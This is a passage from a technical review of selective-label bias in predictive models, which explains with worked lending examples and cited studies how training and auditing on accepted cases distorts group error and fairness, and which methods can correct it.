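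Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women with certain symptoms have a disease, and doctors test 80% of the men but only 40% of the women, regardless of who is ill. Counting the untested as healthy gives a recorded disease rate of 16% for men and 8% for women. A model that uses sex as an input will predict half the risk for women, and may recommend fewer tests for them. The equivalent in lending would be counting every refused applicant as a defaulter. Low scorers in the running example would then appear to repay 25% of the time in A and 8% in B.

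The error comes from false labels, whereas Kilbertus and colleagues studied missing ones. If the researcher in this example dropped the untested patients, the model would learn the correct 20% for both sexes. Chang and Wiens confirm that training on tested patients alone can be consistent when, as in their causal model, testing depends only on recorded characteristics. They add that doctors who test by strict rules leave holes in the data that could widen the differences in performance between groups.

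Because nobody knows the true state of untested patients, Chang and Wiens evaluate their ideas on simulated patients and on real hospital records with simulated testing decisions. Their work makes a strong case that unequal testing can produce unequal error, but it does not measure how much of any real gap in diagnosis comes from unequal testing.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, the electrocardiogram (ECG) study by Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, has data on real untested patients. The researchers trained three large ECG models on emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The models predicted fairly well which of these patients would need a stent or bypass within ten days, with AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770. These patients accounted for about 2,400 hospital visits. The researchers then applied the models to almost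 66,000 visits in which doctors had ordered neither catheterisation nor a stress test. The AUCs for serious heart problems or death within 30 days were between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients whom the models rated as safer were, on average, in more danger.

The two figures refer to different outcomes, so the fall in AUC is not a clean measure of the damage. Untested patients may die of conditions unrelated to blocked arteries, and doctors may avoid an invasive test in people who are already very frail. A second experiment makes the researchers' explanation more convincing. They trained further models on about 13,600 Chinese patients, who had all had a similar test, and applied them to the same untested Americans. Models trained to detect heart attacks reached AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709, so ECGs do help predict what happens to untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which may leave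 no trace on an ECG, scored only 0.310. Among the tenth of patients it rated safest, 34.3% had a serious event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated most at risk.

A simulation using exact probabilities, with no sampling error, reproduced the reversal. This required both selective testing and disease cases that did not show in the model's inputs. With fully targeted testing and 70% of cases invisible, the AUC among untested patients fell to 0.38. Doctors in the simulation acted on a clinical sign that was missing from the model's inputs, so the cause is unrecorded information, not the kind of covariate shift that Kilbertus and colleagues described.

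This is the most striking evidence here that selective labels can ruin a predictor while its performance on tested patients looks good. The results compare tested with untested patients, not sexes or ethnic groups, so they do not yet link that failure to minorities. Breaking down the untested patients' results by sex and race would show whether the failure is worse for groups that doctors test less often, which neither COMPAS nor the credit studies can show.

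## Can group error be measured from accepted cases alone?

To compare a model's errors across groups, a researcher needs outcomes from a representative sample of each group. Developers usually take these outcomes from a test set, the part of the records held out from training. If the records contain only accepted cases, the test set does too, so it measures error only on the kinds of people the earlier policy accepted. A model can then look about equally accurate for two groups even when its errors among all applicants are very different.

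### What a held-out test set leaves out

In the running example, the group-blind predictor trained on the deployed policy's loans has an average squared loss over all applicants that is 0.063 higher for B than for A. Suppose the lender tests it on very many new loans made under the same policy. The average squared loss is then 0.113 for A and 0.122 for B, a gap of 0.009, about a seventh of the true one. The test understates the gap because the predictor is badly wrong only about B's low scorers, who make up 75% of B's applicants but 23% of its loans, and a larger test set from the same policy would not correct this.

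In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) describe a bank in this position, which checks its loan model against standard fairness measures on held-out repayment data. They also found selection bias in 85% of the 14 commonly used fairness benchmark datasets they examined. Coston and colleagues point out that ProPublica's COMPAS data leave out defendants who remained in custody, a gap of the same kind.

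Coston and colleagues measured the effect with 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded 44.9% of them. Nobody knows how the other applicants would have repaid, so they fitted models of funding and default to a fifth of the applications and used them to simulate decisions and outcomes for all applicants. They tested several credit models on all applicants and again on funded applicants only. The test on funded applicants understated the disparity between disadvantaged and other regions for every method. It also overstated accuracy for the models trained only on funded loans and for one method that reweights the data.

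The disparity in that experiment was a difference in average predicted risk. Predictions depend only on recorded features, so a bank can calculate this difference for all its applicants and easily avoid the understatement. Accuracy is harder to measure because it also depends on outcomes, which the bank doesn't have for rejected applicants.

### Equal opportunity on the records

Some developers adjust a model until it meets a fairness criterion. A common one is equal opportunity, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016. In lending, it requires a rule to accept the same share of reliable payers, known as the true positive rate, in every group. To equalise this rate, the lender can set a separate score cut-off for each group, choosing at random among applicants at the cut-off if necessary. Kallus and Zhou study the inequality that remains when the lender equalises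 the rate on accepted cases and then applies the rule to everyone. They call it "residual unfairness".

Suppose the lender in the running example uses its old loans to design a new rule. In A, 590 of the 700 borrowers repaid, and 540 of those had high scores. If the rule accepts only high scorers in A, its true positive rate for that group is 91.5% on the records. In B, 57 of the 65 borrowers repaid, and 45 of those had high scores. To match A's rate, the rule must accept all of B's high scorers and about 60% of its low scorers.

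Among all applicants, the rates are no longer equal. The rule accepts 84.4% of A's reliable payers (540 of 640) but only 70.7% of B's (about 117 of 165). To match A's true rate, the lender would need to accept about 79% of B's low scorers. The lender underestimates how many reliable payers it turns away, because most of B's reliable payers with low scores never got a loan and so aren't in the records.

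Kallus and Zhou prove a general version of this with a short calculation. Let F_g(θ) be the share of reliable payers in group g who score at or below θ, and whom a cut-off at θ would therefore refuse. Write F_g^acc for this share among accepted cases and F_g^all for the share among all applicants, and let

Δ_g = F_g^acc(θ_g) − F_g^all(θ_g).

The lender chose the cut-offs so that F_A^acc(θ_A) = F_B^acc(θ_B). Among all applicants, A's true positive rate exceeds B's by F_B^all(θ_B) − F_A^all(θ_A). Adding and subtracting the common value from the records turns this into

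Δ_A − Δ_B.

In the example, Δ_A is about −7 percentage points and Δ_B about −21, so B's true positive rate is about 14 points lower than A's.

The sign of the difference depends on how harshly the old policy screened each group. Kallus and Zhou use the term "disparate benefit of the doubt" for a policy that accepts people with less promising scores from one group than from the other. In the strongest version, the reliable payers accepted from A have lower scores overall than the full set of A's reliable payers, and the reverse is true for B. Then Δ_A can't be negative and Δ_B can't be positive, so equalising on the records can never favour B.

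Few lenders would behave like that, since a lender that wants to make money picks higher scorers from both groups. Kallus and Zhou therefore also prove a version in which the records overstate scores in both groups, but more so in B. The running example fits this version. High scorers make up 84% of A's reliable payers but 92% of those with loans, and 27% of B's reliable payers but 79% of those with loans. In their own simulated loan market, Kallus and Zhou found that equalising the two groups' true positive rates on the records, at any level between 58% and 95%, left the disadvantaged group worse off among all applicants.

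Kallus and Zhou also report two results that limit the argument. First, the adjustment works if acceptance depends on group membership alone. A lender that accepted half of A and a tenth of B by lottery would have few records from B, but those records would represent B's applicants, so a rate equalised between the groups in the records would also be equal between them among all applicants. Second, the residual unfairness can fall on either group. In data on credit-card holders, the adjusted rules disadvantaged the younger half when Kallus and Zhou removed the people with the lowest incomes, and the older half when they instead removed those with the lowest income per dependant.

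The formula explains the error, but the lender can't use it to correct the error from accepted cases alone, because Δ_g depends on scores among all reliable payers, including those who never got a loan. The lender needs further data or assumptions about the people it didn't lend to.

### Stop and frisk in New York

Kallus and Zhou supplied such assumptions in a study of "Stop, Question, and Frisk", a New York programme that let police stop people in public on reasonable suspicion. Officers made about 600,000 stops in 2011, and around 90% turned up no evidence of a crime. The records cover only people who were stopped, so being in them is a burden, whereas in lending it is a benefit. Harsh treatment also affects the data differently than in lending. If officers stop members of one group on slight suspicion, the records contain many innocent-looking members of that group. A cut-off that spares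 most of them may spare fewer innocent people in the city at large.

The researchers trained a logistic regression on stops for suspected weapon possession to predict whether a search would find nothing. Its inputs included the police precinct, the person's sex and 30 indicators of the officer's reasons for suspicion. They imagined the police using the model to choose whom to stop, and adjusted it so that it wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the records. A second version met a stricter criterion, equalised odds, which also requires the model to miss the same share of weapon carriers in every group.

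The target population was the whole city. Kallus and Zhou took the number of residents of each race in each precinct from census survey data and weighted the stops to match. They assumed that, within a precinct and racial group, the other inputs had the same distribution among residents as among people stopped. They also assumed that selection depended only on recorded features. The table gives the percentage of innocent people each version would target.

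| Group | Equal opportunity, records | Equal opportunity, city | Equalised odds, records | Equalised odds, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Black | 11 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Black Hispanic | 11 | 15 | 14 | 19 |
| White Hispanic | 11 | 20 | 14 | 22 |
| Other | 11 | 16 | 14 | 17 |

Every other group fares worse than white residents under both versions. In the records, the stricter version also missed 20% of weapon carriers in every group, but across the city it would miss an estimated 22% of white carriers and 12% of white Hispanic carriers.

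The assumption about the other inputs is hard to believe. They include reasons for suspicion such as "furtive movement", which an officer records after deciding to make a stop, and most residents would give an officer no such reason. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of how many innocent New Yorkers the model would target. Under this assumption, a group's rate in the city can differ from its rate in the records only because the group's residents live in a different mix of precincts from the people stopped. The study still shows that this difference alone can undo an adjustment that looked exact on the records.

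### Filling in the missing outcomes

A lender can also audit the policy it is using now. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi et al.) proves that a policy can show no disparity among the people it accepts and still have a large one in the whole population. For equal opportunity, a test on accepted cases can't detect any disparity, because it leaves out the reliable payers the policy rejected. The measured true positive rate is therefore 100% in every group.

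Another measure is accuracy parity, which compares the share of correct decisions in each group. A decision is correct if the lender accepts someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. In the running example, 80% of the lender's decisions about all applicants in A are correct, but only 42% of those in B. Among accepted cases, the share of correct decisions is the repayment rate, which is 84.3% for A and 87.7% for B, so a lender that looked only at these cases would conclude that its decisions about B were slightly better.

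The obvious remedy is to predict the missing outcomes and audit the completed data. As with the repayment rates estimated earlier, the resulting error depends on r · e, where r is a group's rejection rate and e is the average prediction error (predicted minus true repayment) among its rejected members. For accuracy, Valdrighi and colleagues show that this term has the opposite sign. Refusing someone is correct only if they would default, so overstating repayment among rejected applicants makes the refusals look worse than they were. This gives

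estimated accuracy = true accuracy − r · e.

If the lender fills in the missing outcomes with its group-blind predictions, the estimate is 17.6 points too high for B and 0.5 points too low for A. The estimated gap is 20 points, about half the true gap of 38. The predictions understate B's repayment rate, which makes the lender's refusals look more justified than they were.

For equal opportunity, filling in outcomes changes only the estimated number of reliable payers. The deployed policy accepted 57 reliable payers from B. The lender estimates that B has about 130 in total, but it has 165, so the lender calculates a true positive rate of 43.9% instead of 34.5%. The table compares the three ways of auditing the deployed policy.

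| Outcomes used | Correct decisions, A | Correct decisions, B | Reliable payers accepted, A | Reliable payers accepted, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted cases only | 84.3% | 87.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Missing outcomes predicted | 79.5% | 59.6% | 91.6% | 43.9% |
| True outcomes | 80.0% | 42.0% | 92.2% | 34.5% |

In this example, predicting the rejected applicants' outcomes works better than ignoring those applicants, but it still hides much of the problem. Even a predictor that is equally accurate for both groups can give the wrong gap. If it understated repayment by 10 points among the rejected members of each group, the estimated accuracy would be about 1 point too high for A and 7 points too high for B, because the lender rejects a much larger share of B. The estimated gap is right only if the rejection rate times the prediction error, r · e, is the same in both groups.

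Valdrighi and colleagues use this to guarantee that the true accuracy gap stays below a given limit if the estimated gap and the difference in r · e are each at most half that limit. The lender doesn't know e, because it depends on the missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore bound it by reweighting people whom earlier policies accepted, which requires overlap.

They tested the approach in a simulated credit market based on FICO scores, in which a borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default. One algorithm maximised only profit, and three others also had fairness penalties, which the researchers calculated from accepted cases only. The penalty for unequal opportunity was therefore always zero. All four algorithms behaved similarly, and the actual gap between the groups' true positive rates ranged from 0.30 to 0.41. When the researchers gave one of the fairness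 algorithms the true outcomes, its gap fell to 0.05. Their own algorithm, which predicts missing outcomes and accepts more people to keep its predictions reliable, reached 0.03. But it earned much less, growing from 1,000 units to about 1,246, while the profit-only algorithm grew from the same amount to about 1,625.

The new algorithm did less well with accuracy parity in the same credit market, where its gap was 0.07 and the profit-seeking algorithm's was 0.04. In a simulation of school admissions, no algorithm got the difference in qualification rates below 0.12, even with the true outcomes. The researchers trained each algorithm only once, so the spread across their ten repetitions doesn't include variation from training. The simulations also use invented rules for how people respond to decisions, so they can't prove that it is "possible to deploy fair AI in real-world scenarios" with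 incomplete data, although Valdrighi and colleagues write that they do in a plain-language summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

### Ranges instead of single values

The lender's records limit the possible values of a group's error even without assumptions about the people the lender rejected. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* starts from the fact that any repayment rate from 0 to 1 among people without recorded outcomes fits the data if we make no assumptions about how the decision-maker selected people.

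The lender has outcomes for 15 of B's 150 low scorers, and on average 12 of those 15 repay. The repayment rate for all 150 could be anywhere from 8% (12/150), if none of the other 135 would have repaid, to 98% (147/150), if all of them would have. The range is 90 points wide because 90% of the applicants have no outcome, so collecting more data under the same policy would not narrow it. The 70% rate the lender needs falls within this range, so the lender can't tell from its records whether lending to these people would be profitable.

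The same method gives ranges for group error. Suppose a rule accepts every high scorer and refuses every low scorer. In A, it wrongly accepts the 60 high scorers who default and wrongly refuses the 50 to 150 low scorers who would repay, so A's error rate is between 14% and 26%. The same calculation for B gives between 8.5% and 76%. The true rates are 20% for A and 62.5% for B, but because the ranges overlap, we can't even tell from the records which group has the higher error rate.

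Fawkes and colleagues calculated similar ranges for models trained on their 14 benchmark datasets and found that small amounts of missing or mismeasured data could make a fairness measure uninformative. For one model that predicts income from census data, allowing up to 5% of people to be missing and up to 5% of outcomes to be wrong raised the upper limit on its unfairness to the highest value the measure can take. Measures that don't use outcomes, such as the difference in acceptance rates, were less affected. These are worst cases, and a lender has more information than the calculation assumes, because it knows the features of the people it rejected and what its model predicts for them.

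Two rules can sometimes be compared even when the range of possible error for each is wide, because the same missing outcomes affect both. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses this to study the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of results that no rule can improve on in one respect without doing worse in another. The paper measures accuracy by each group's error rate and fairness by the difference in acceptance rates. To test whether an existing rule is on the frontier, it assumes that the rule would have been right about every missing case. If another rule still has lower error in both groups and is at least as fair, it is better than the existing rule whatever the missing outcomes are.

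Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, all with the same recorded features. In each group, 60 have repaid, 20 have defaulted and 20 have no recorded outcome. A new rule would refuse everyone. The rule does best if all 20 applicants with no recorded outcome would default, but even then it makes 60 mistakes per group, while accepting everyone makes 40. Accepting everyone therefore makes fewer mistakes in both groups whatever the missing outcomes are, and it keeps their acceptance rates equal.

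The comparison works only where more than half of the people concerned have recorded outcomes. Proving that reversing some decisions would reduce a group's error requires the known mistakes among those decisions to outnumber the known successes and the missing cases combined. Only a tenth of B's low scorers have a recorded outcome, so no such proof is possible for them. The paper's theorem also assumes that every kind of person sometimes has an observed outcome, so it does not apply to a lender with a strict cut-off.

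A lender can narrow the ranges by making assumptions that others can dispute. If it assumes that the low scorers it rejected from B would repay no more often than those it accepted, the upper limit falls from 98% to 80%. If it assumes both selection on recorded features and overlap, the range shrinks, apart from sampling error, to the 80% observed among accepted cases. That value is correct in the running example, but the 15 outcomes would look the same if the lender's officers had picked the 15 best applicants they could find.

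## What can be corrected using the data already collected?

If acceptance depended only on recorded features, and every kind of applicant had some chance of a loan, a lender can correct its predictor without making new loans. The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting, which weights each accepted case by one divided by its chance of acceptance. A low-scoring member of B had a one-in-ten chance of a loan, so each one who received a loan counts as ten applicants.

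### How weighting restores the target risk

Let a be the overall acceptance rate. A case with features x and z is π₀(accept | x, z)/a times as common among accepted cases (Q) as among applicants (P). Dividing its loss by π₀ cancels the part of that factor that varies between applicants:

E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y) / π₀(accept | X, Z)] = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)] / a = R(f) / a.

Since a is the same for every predictor, the predictor with the lowest weighted loss also has the lowest risk among applicants. The lender can remove a by dividing the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights. If every applicant's chance of acceptance is above some positive minimum, the weights are bounded and the uniform-convergence argument applies to the weighted losses, so ERM is again consistent for P. Laforgue and Clémençon prove, for a more general scheme, that the error shrinks at a rate of the same order as with unbiased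 data if the analyst knows how the selection worked.

In the running example, high scorers have a weight of 1, low scorers in A a weight of 2 and low scorers in B a weight of 10. The group-blind prediction for low scorers becomes

(2 · 50 + 10 · 12) / (2 · 100 + 10 · 15) = 220/350 = 0.629,

which is the value that outcomes for all applicants would have given.

Weighting makes the prediction less precise. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. For the 115 low scorers with loans, it is 350²/(100 · 2² + 15 · 10²), or about 64. The weighted prediction depends heavily on a few borrowers. One more default among the 15 from B would lower it by 0.029, compared with 0.009 without weights.

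Here, weighting reduces the expected squared error of the low-score prediction, measured against 0.629, from about 0.010 to 0.003. But with this number of loans, weighting would make the prediction less accurate on average if the repayment rate of B's low scorers were less than about 13 percentage points above that of A's, instead of 30. *Fighting Sampling Bias* reports a similar trade-off in credit scoring, where a small reduction in bias can improve a model considerably but too much emphasis on removing bias makes its predictions worse.

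Weighting reduces B's error and increases A's, but does not make them equal. The restored prediction is still 0.171 too low for B's low scorers and 0.129 too high for A's. The lender could equalise the errors by counting the two groups' low scorers equally, which gives a prediction of 0.65, but it would then no longer be minimising risk in the target population. It could also let the predictor use group membership, which would remove the need for weights. Each kind of applicant would have its own estimate, and because all cases of one kind have the same weight, the weights would cancel.

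### Where weighting breaks down

If the lender had accepted one in a hundred of B's low scorers instead of one in ten, it would expect 1.5 such loans, each with a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would be about 8. There would also be a 22% chance of no such loans, in which case the weighted prediction would be based only on A's borrowers. Analysts often cap large weights to limit this instability. In the original example, a cap of 5 makes the prediction steadier but brings back some of the bias, giving a prediction of 0.582.

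A lender that used a scoring program may know each applicant's chance of acceptance, but one that relied on loan officers has to estimate it from their decisions. If it models those decisions badly, the weights will be wrong. For example, a model that uses the score but not the group puts the acceptance rate of all low scorers at 115/350, or 33%. They then all get the same weight, and the prediction stays at 0.539. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the lender can at least test a model of past decisions in the usual way, since every applicant received a decision, even if many have no outcome.

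That test does not reveal whether the officers relied on something unrecorded. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* derives the resulting error from Bayes' rule. Suppose a share h of patients have a form of heart disease that does not show on an electrocardiogram. Among patients with the same trace x, doctors test a share t₁(x) of those with the hidden disease and t₀(x) of those without it. The odds of hidden disease among tested patients are then

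h/(1 − h) · t₁(x)/t₀(x).

In the paper's simulation with fully targeted testing, among patients with the least suspicious trace, doctors test 81.5% of those with hidden disease, because other signs alert them, but only 13.5% of those without it. The odds of disease are therefore six times higher among the tested patients than among all patients with that trace. For the most suspicious trace, doctors test 90% of patients whether or not they have the disease, so the odds don't change. Weights based on the trace can't correct this distortion, because all tested patients with the same trace get the same weight. Likewise, if loan officers lend only to the low scorers in B with a steady rent history, the recorded repayment rate for low scorers in B is 95%, and no weights based on score and group can change it.

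Weighting also cannot help with a kind of applicant that the lender never accepted. The formula divides by zero and, more fundamentally, the data contain no such cases to weight. If B's low scorers never get loans, the weighted average converges to the risk over the other 850 applicants, and the group-blind prediction for low scorers stays at 0.5.

Another lender's records may fill such a gap. Laforgue and Clémençon study several biased samples that together cover the target population, even if none does alone. Suppose one lender accepts high scorers and A's low scorers, while another accepts high scorers and B's low scorers. Both draw on the same pool of applicants, and an analyst knows both rules. Because both lenders accept high scorers, the analyst can use them to put the two samples on a common scale and reconstruct the full population. The method works only if such shared cases link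 the samples, directly or through other samples, and it can't recover a kind of applicant whom every lender refuses.

### Predicting the missing outcomes

A lender can also use reject inference, which means predicting whether rejected applicants would have repaid and then training on everyone, instead of giving accepted cases more weight. Coston and colleagues fit an outcome model to the accepted cases and use it in two ways. The first fills in predicted probabilities for rejected applicants only. The second also replaces the known outcomes of accepted applicants with predicted probabilities, which smooths out chance variation. Both assume that acceptance depended only on recorded features and that applicants with any given features had some chance of being accepted (overlap).

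In the running example, an outcome model that uses both score and group predicts a repayment probability of 0.5 for A's 100 rejected low scorers and 0.8 for B's 135. Adding the 62 known repayments gives 220 expected repayments among 350 low scorers. A group-blind predictor trained on the completed data learns 0.629, as it did with weighting. But if the outcome model is also group-blind, it predicts 0.539 for every rejected low scorer, and the final predictor learns 0.539 again. Filling in outcomes corrects the bias only if the outcome model captures a difference that the final predictor can't.

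The way missing outcomes are filled in also affects the result. Hard cut-off augmentation, a traditional technique, labels each rejected applicant as a payer or a defaulter according to whether the predicted probability passes a threshold. With the group-blind model and a threshold of 0.7, all 235 rejected low scorers become defaulters, and the apparent repayment rate of low scorers falls to 18%. Valdrighi and colleagues avoid this distortion by drawing each missing outcome at random with the predicted probability. Parcelling sorts rejected applicants into score bands and assigns them a higher default rate than accepted applicants in the same band. It can allow for unrecorded information, but only if the lender correctly guesses the difference in default rates.

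Coston and colleagues tested their methods on the Australian loan applications, using simulated decisions and defaults. Across all applicants, models trained with filled-in outcomes ranked risk better than every model trained on funded loans alone, and only one of the funded-loan models had a smaller disparity between disadvantaged and other regions. The models trained with filled-in outcomes also had smaller disparities than a method that reweighted the funded loans, although the researchers suspect that this method had settled on a poor solution.

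The test was favourable because selection in the simulation depended only on recorded features, and the researchers used random forests, which average many decision trees, both to generate the defaults and to predict them. Real defaults were also rare, at about 2% of funded loans, so the fifth of the applications that the researchers used to build the simulation would have contained only about 13.

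*Fighting Sampling Bias* had better test data, a set of microloans that a lender had approved at random, so its results reflect how ordinary applicants repaid. Its own method, which labels only selected rejected applications, outperformed the alternatives, but the paper concludes that reject inference has "modest potential" to improve credit models. Better evaluation produced larger gains. Choosing the acceptance rate using a performance estimate that included rejected applicants raised profit by about 8%, though that estimate requires prior knowledge of how often rejected applicants would default.

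A lender can also combine prediction with weighting. A "doubly robust" estimate starts with the outcome model's predictions for everyone and adds the weighted average of its errors on accepted cases. The estimate is right on average if either the outcome model or the acceptance chances are right. In the running example, the group-blind outcome model is wrong, but adding its weighted errors raises the prediction from 0.539 to 0.629. If officers used unrecorded information, both parts are usually wrong, and combining them does not help.

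### Learning from the features of rejected applicants

Rateike and colleagues train a variational autoencoder on the recorded features of both accepted and rejected people. This neural network compresses each person's record into a few numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the record. The system then learns decisions from the compressed records. Because it learns the compression from both groups, it has less to learn from the few known outcomes, and its results vary less from one run to the next. They still weight the part of the training that predicts outcomes.

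On the COMPAS data, the new system, which learns from both accepted and rejected people, had an average utility of 0.062 during learning. The earlier method of Kilbertus and colleagues, which learns from accepted people only, had an average utility of 0.036 with a fairness constraint. The difference between the groups' acceptance rates was about the same, at 0.104 for the new system and 0.108 for the earlier method. A version of the new system that ignored rejected people once decisions began reached only 0.023 in utility.

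These gains came partly from new data, because the system made decisions over 200 rounds, with some chance of accepting anyone, and so kept collecting outcomes. Rateike and colleagues also assume that the quality they want to reward is equally common in both groups, and that the recorded outcome is a biased measure of it. A lender that wants to predict repayment may have no reason to make these assumptions. In the running example, the lender can use the rejected applicants' features to learn that B supplies 150 of the 350 low scorers, which it needs to know for weighting, but not to learn how many of the 135 rejected ones would repay.

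### Comparing strict and lenient officers

If applicants reach loan officers at random, differences between officers can reveal the effect of unrecorded information. In their work on multiple decision-makers, Chen and colleagues treat the officer as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether an applicant gets a loan but has no other connection with repayment.

In the earlier example, half of B's low scorers are steady renters, who repay 95% of the time, and the others repay 65% of the time. A strict officer lends to half of the steady renters and none of the others. A lenient officer lends to all the steady renters and half of the others. If each officer sees 100 applicants, the strict officer makes 25 loans and the lenient officer makes 75, of which 23.75 and 63.75 are repaid on average. The repayment rate in the pooled records is 87.5%. But the lenient officer's 50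 extra loans bring 40 extra repayments, a rate of 80%, which is the true average for the group.

For any number of officers, numbered by Z, the general formula is

P(Y = 1 | x) = Cov(D · Y, Z | x) / Cov(D, Z | x),

where D is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, and x now includes the group. The formula requires more than random assignment. It works in the example because the lenient officer's acceptance rate is 50 points higher for both kinds of renter. If the strict officer instead lent to all the steady renters, the lenient officer's extra loans would all go to the others, and the formula would give 65%. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct only if differences in leniency are uncorrelated with the unrecorded part of repayment, and they consider this too strong an assumption for many real settings.

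Without it, the officers' records still narrow the range of possible repayment rates. The lenient officer's records alone show that between 63.75% and 88.75% of these applicants would repay, depending on how many of the 25 without a loan would have repaid. With several officers, an analyst can take the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. Chen and colleagues then train a predictor to minimise its worst-case error over that range.

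They tested both versions on 10,459 approved home loans with known outcomes, hiding some outcomes based on the decisions of ten simulated officers. Weighting on recorded features did about as well as no correction. The new methods' advantage over the uncorrected predictor grew as the unrecorded variable had more influence on decisions, especially for the range-based version. That version was more accurate even when the exact formula was valid, perhaps because the formula requires a ratio that is hard to estimate. The experiment measured only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show which groups would benefit.

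### Relying on expert judgement

The methods described so far need outcomes for every kind of case. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in missing outcomes with the experts' judgement where the experts agree. They first predict the human decision, and if the predicted chance of a positive decision is below 5%, they treat the experts' judgement as the true outcome. They then weight the remaining cases in the usual way.

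On partly artificial child-welfare data, built so that staff were right, the method corrected the model's poor predictions for calls that staff had confidently screened out. With the real staff decisions, it made no difference to overall ranking performance, probably because staff had confidently screened out few calls.

Most organisations record only one expert's decision per case, so agreement between experts is hard to observe. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, estimate how strongly each expert's past decisions influence the model's prediction for a case. A confident prediction suggests agreement if it depends on many experts rather than one. In child-welfare screening, where the recorded outcome was removal from the home, their method significantly improved precision on cases that staff considered risky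 but whose risk that outcome did not capture.

Experts may agree because they share a prejudice. If every officer refuses B's low scorers, this method records all 150 as defaulters. A predictor that uses group membership then gives them a repayment probability of 0, and one that ignores it gives all low scorers 0.286. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest comparing groups before relying on agreement, but they accept that this comparison can't establish whether the experts are right.

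An organisation can instead ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors had limited treatment, or another event such as organ failure had intervened, before anyone could tell whether the patient would recover. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. The researchers trained a neural network on the known outcomes and, where the outcome was unknown, penalised it for departing from the experts' average estimate. The table shows results for three versions.

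| Version of the network | Ranking of patients with known outcomes (AUC) | Squared error for known outcomes | Average distance from experts for unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate use of expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong use of expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The AUC barely changes across the three versions, so a researcher who looked only at ranking would miss the difference between them. Of the patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered. Giving every one of them a 68% chance of recovery would have produced a squared error of about 0.218, lower than that of either version using expert estimates. The estimates are not the only cause of the higher error, because the moderate and strong versions also counted known poor outcomes 8 and 32 times as heavily as good ones. A decision-tree model that used the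 experts' average as the missing outcome achieved a better trade-off, cutting its distance from the experts from 0.405 to 0.164 while its squared error rose from 0.120 to 0.173.

The conflict between the two goals suggests that patients with similar recorded features had different prospects, or at least that the experts thought so. Doctors may have limited treatment because of signs missing from the data, or the experts may have been too pessimistic. No outcome exists to show which explanation is right. A lender that asked its officers about refused applicants would have the same problem, because the officers might repeat the doubts that led to the refusals.

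### Guarding against the worst plausible selection

Sahoo and colleagues don't try to recover the missing outcomes. They assume a limit on how much unrecorded information affected selection, and look for the predictor with the smallest loss in the worst case that the limit allows. The limit is a number Γ of at least 1. Among people with the same recorded features,

1/Γ ≤ P(selected | x, y) / P(selected | x) ≤ Γ.

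Recorded features can influence selection to any degree, as long as every kind of person has some chance of being selected. At Γ = 1, unrecorded information doesn't affect selection. Sahoo and colleagues show that an analyst can find the predictor with the best worst-case performance by minimising a modified loss on the biased data. This loss gives extra weight to the largest errors among people with similar features. If the class of predictors is too limited to treat each kind of person separately, the analyst also has to weight the cases to match the target population.

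Suppose that among B's low scorers, officers lend only to those with a steady rent history. The records then show a 5% default rate, while the true rate among all of B's low scorers is 20%. At Γ = 4, the default rate could be up to four times the recorded rate, or 20%. Under squared loss, the safest prediction is the possible repayment rate closest to one half, here 0.8, which happens to be the true rate.

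The same caution can harm the group that the lender already accepts too rarely. If the officers had chosen among B's low scorers at random, the records would correctly show 20% defaults. At Γ = 2, the method would allow for a default rate of 40%, predict a repayment probability of 0.6 and refuse applicants worth accepting. High scorers, with 10% recorded defaults, would get a prediction of 0.8 and still be accepted. The method moves predictions towards one half whether the records understate or overstate a group's default rate.

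Sahoo and colleagues trained one set of models on about 400,000 responses to an online health survey with a response rate of 2% to 10%. They tested these models on 423,807 responses to a telephone survey with a response rate of 44%, using a mental-health score that they had partly reconstructed for the telephone sample. As Γ rose, loss on the online survey rose and loss on the telephone survey fell, but beyond some point the telephone loss rose too. In a second test, they resampled hospital records to create bias and predicted how long patients would stay in intensive care. Larger values of Γ again reduced loss in the original population and raised it in the biased one. A lender without outcomes from its target population could not run such a test to choose Γ, and would have to justify the value from what it knows about its officers.

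The table compares the methods for a lender that accepts too few members of B.

| Method | Needs overlap? | Needs selection on recorded features? | Effect for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | Yes | Yes | Restores B's share of the training objective, but a shared predictor can still fit B worse |
| Predicting missing outcomes | Yes, unless the extrapolation is correct | Yes | Matches weighting in the example if the outcome model uses the group, and changes nothing if it doesn't |
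| Using rejected applicants' features | Yes | Yes | Can make learning more stable, but adds no outcomes for B |
| Comparing officers | Yes, across all officers together | No, but needs random assignment, and a further assumption for exact answers | Can correct records that misstate B's repayment rate |
| Relying on expert agreement | Not where experts agree | Yes, for the remaining cases | Records B's applicants as defaulters if officers consistently refuse them |
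| Asking experts about missing outcomes | No, if the experts are accurate | No, if the experts are accurate | Helps only if the experts judge B more accurately than the old policy did |
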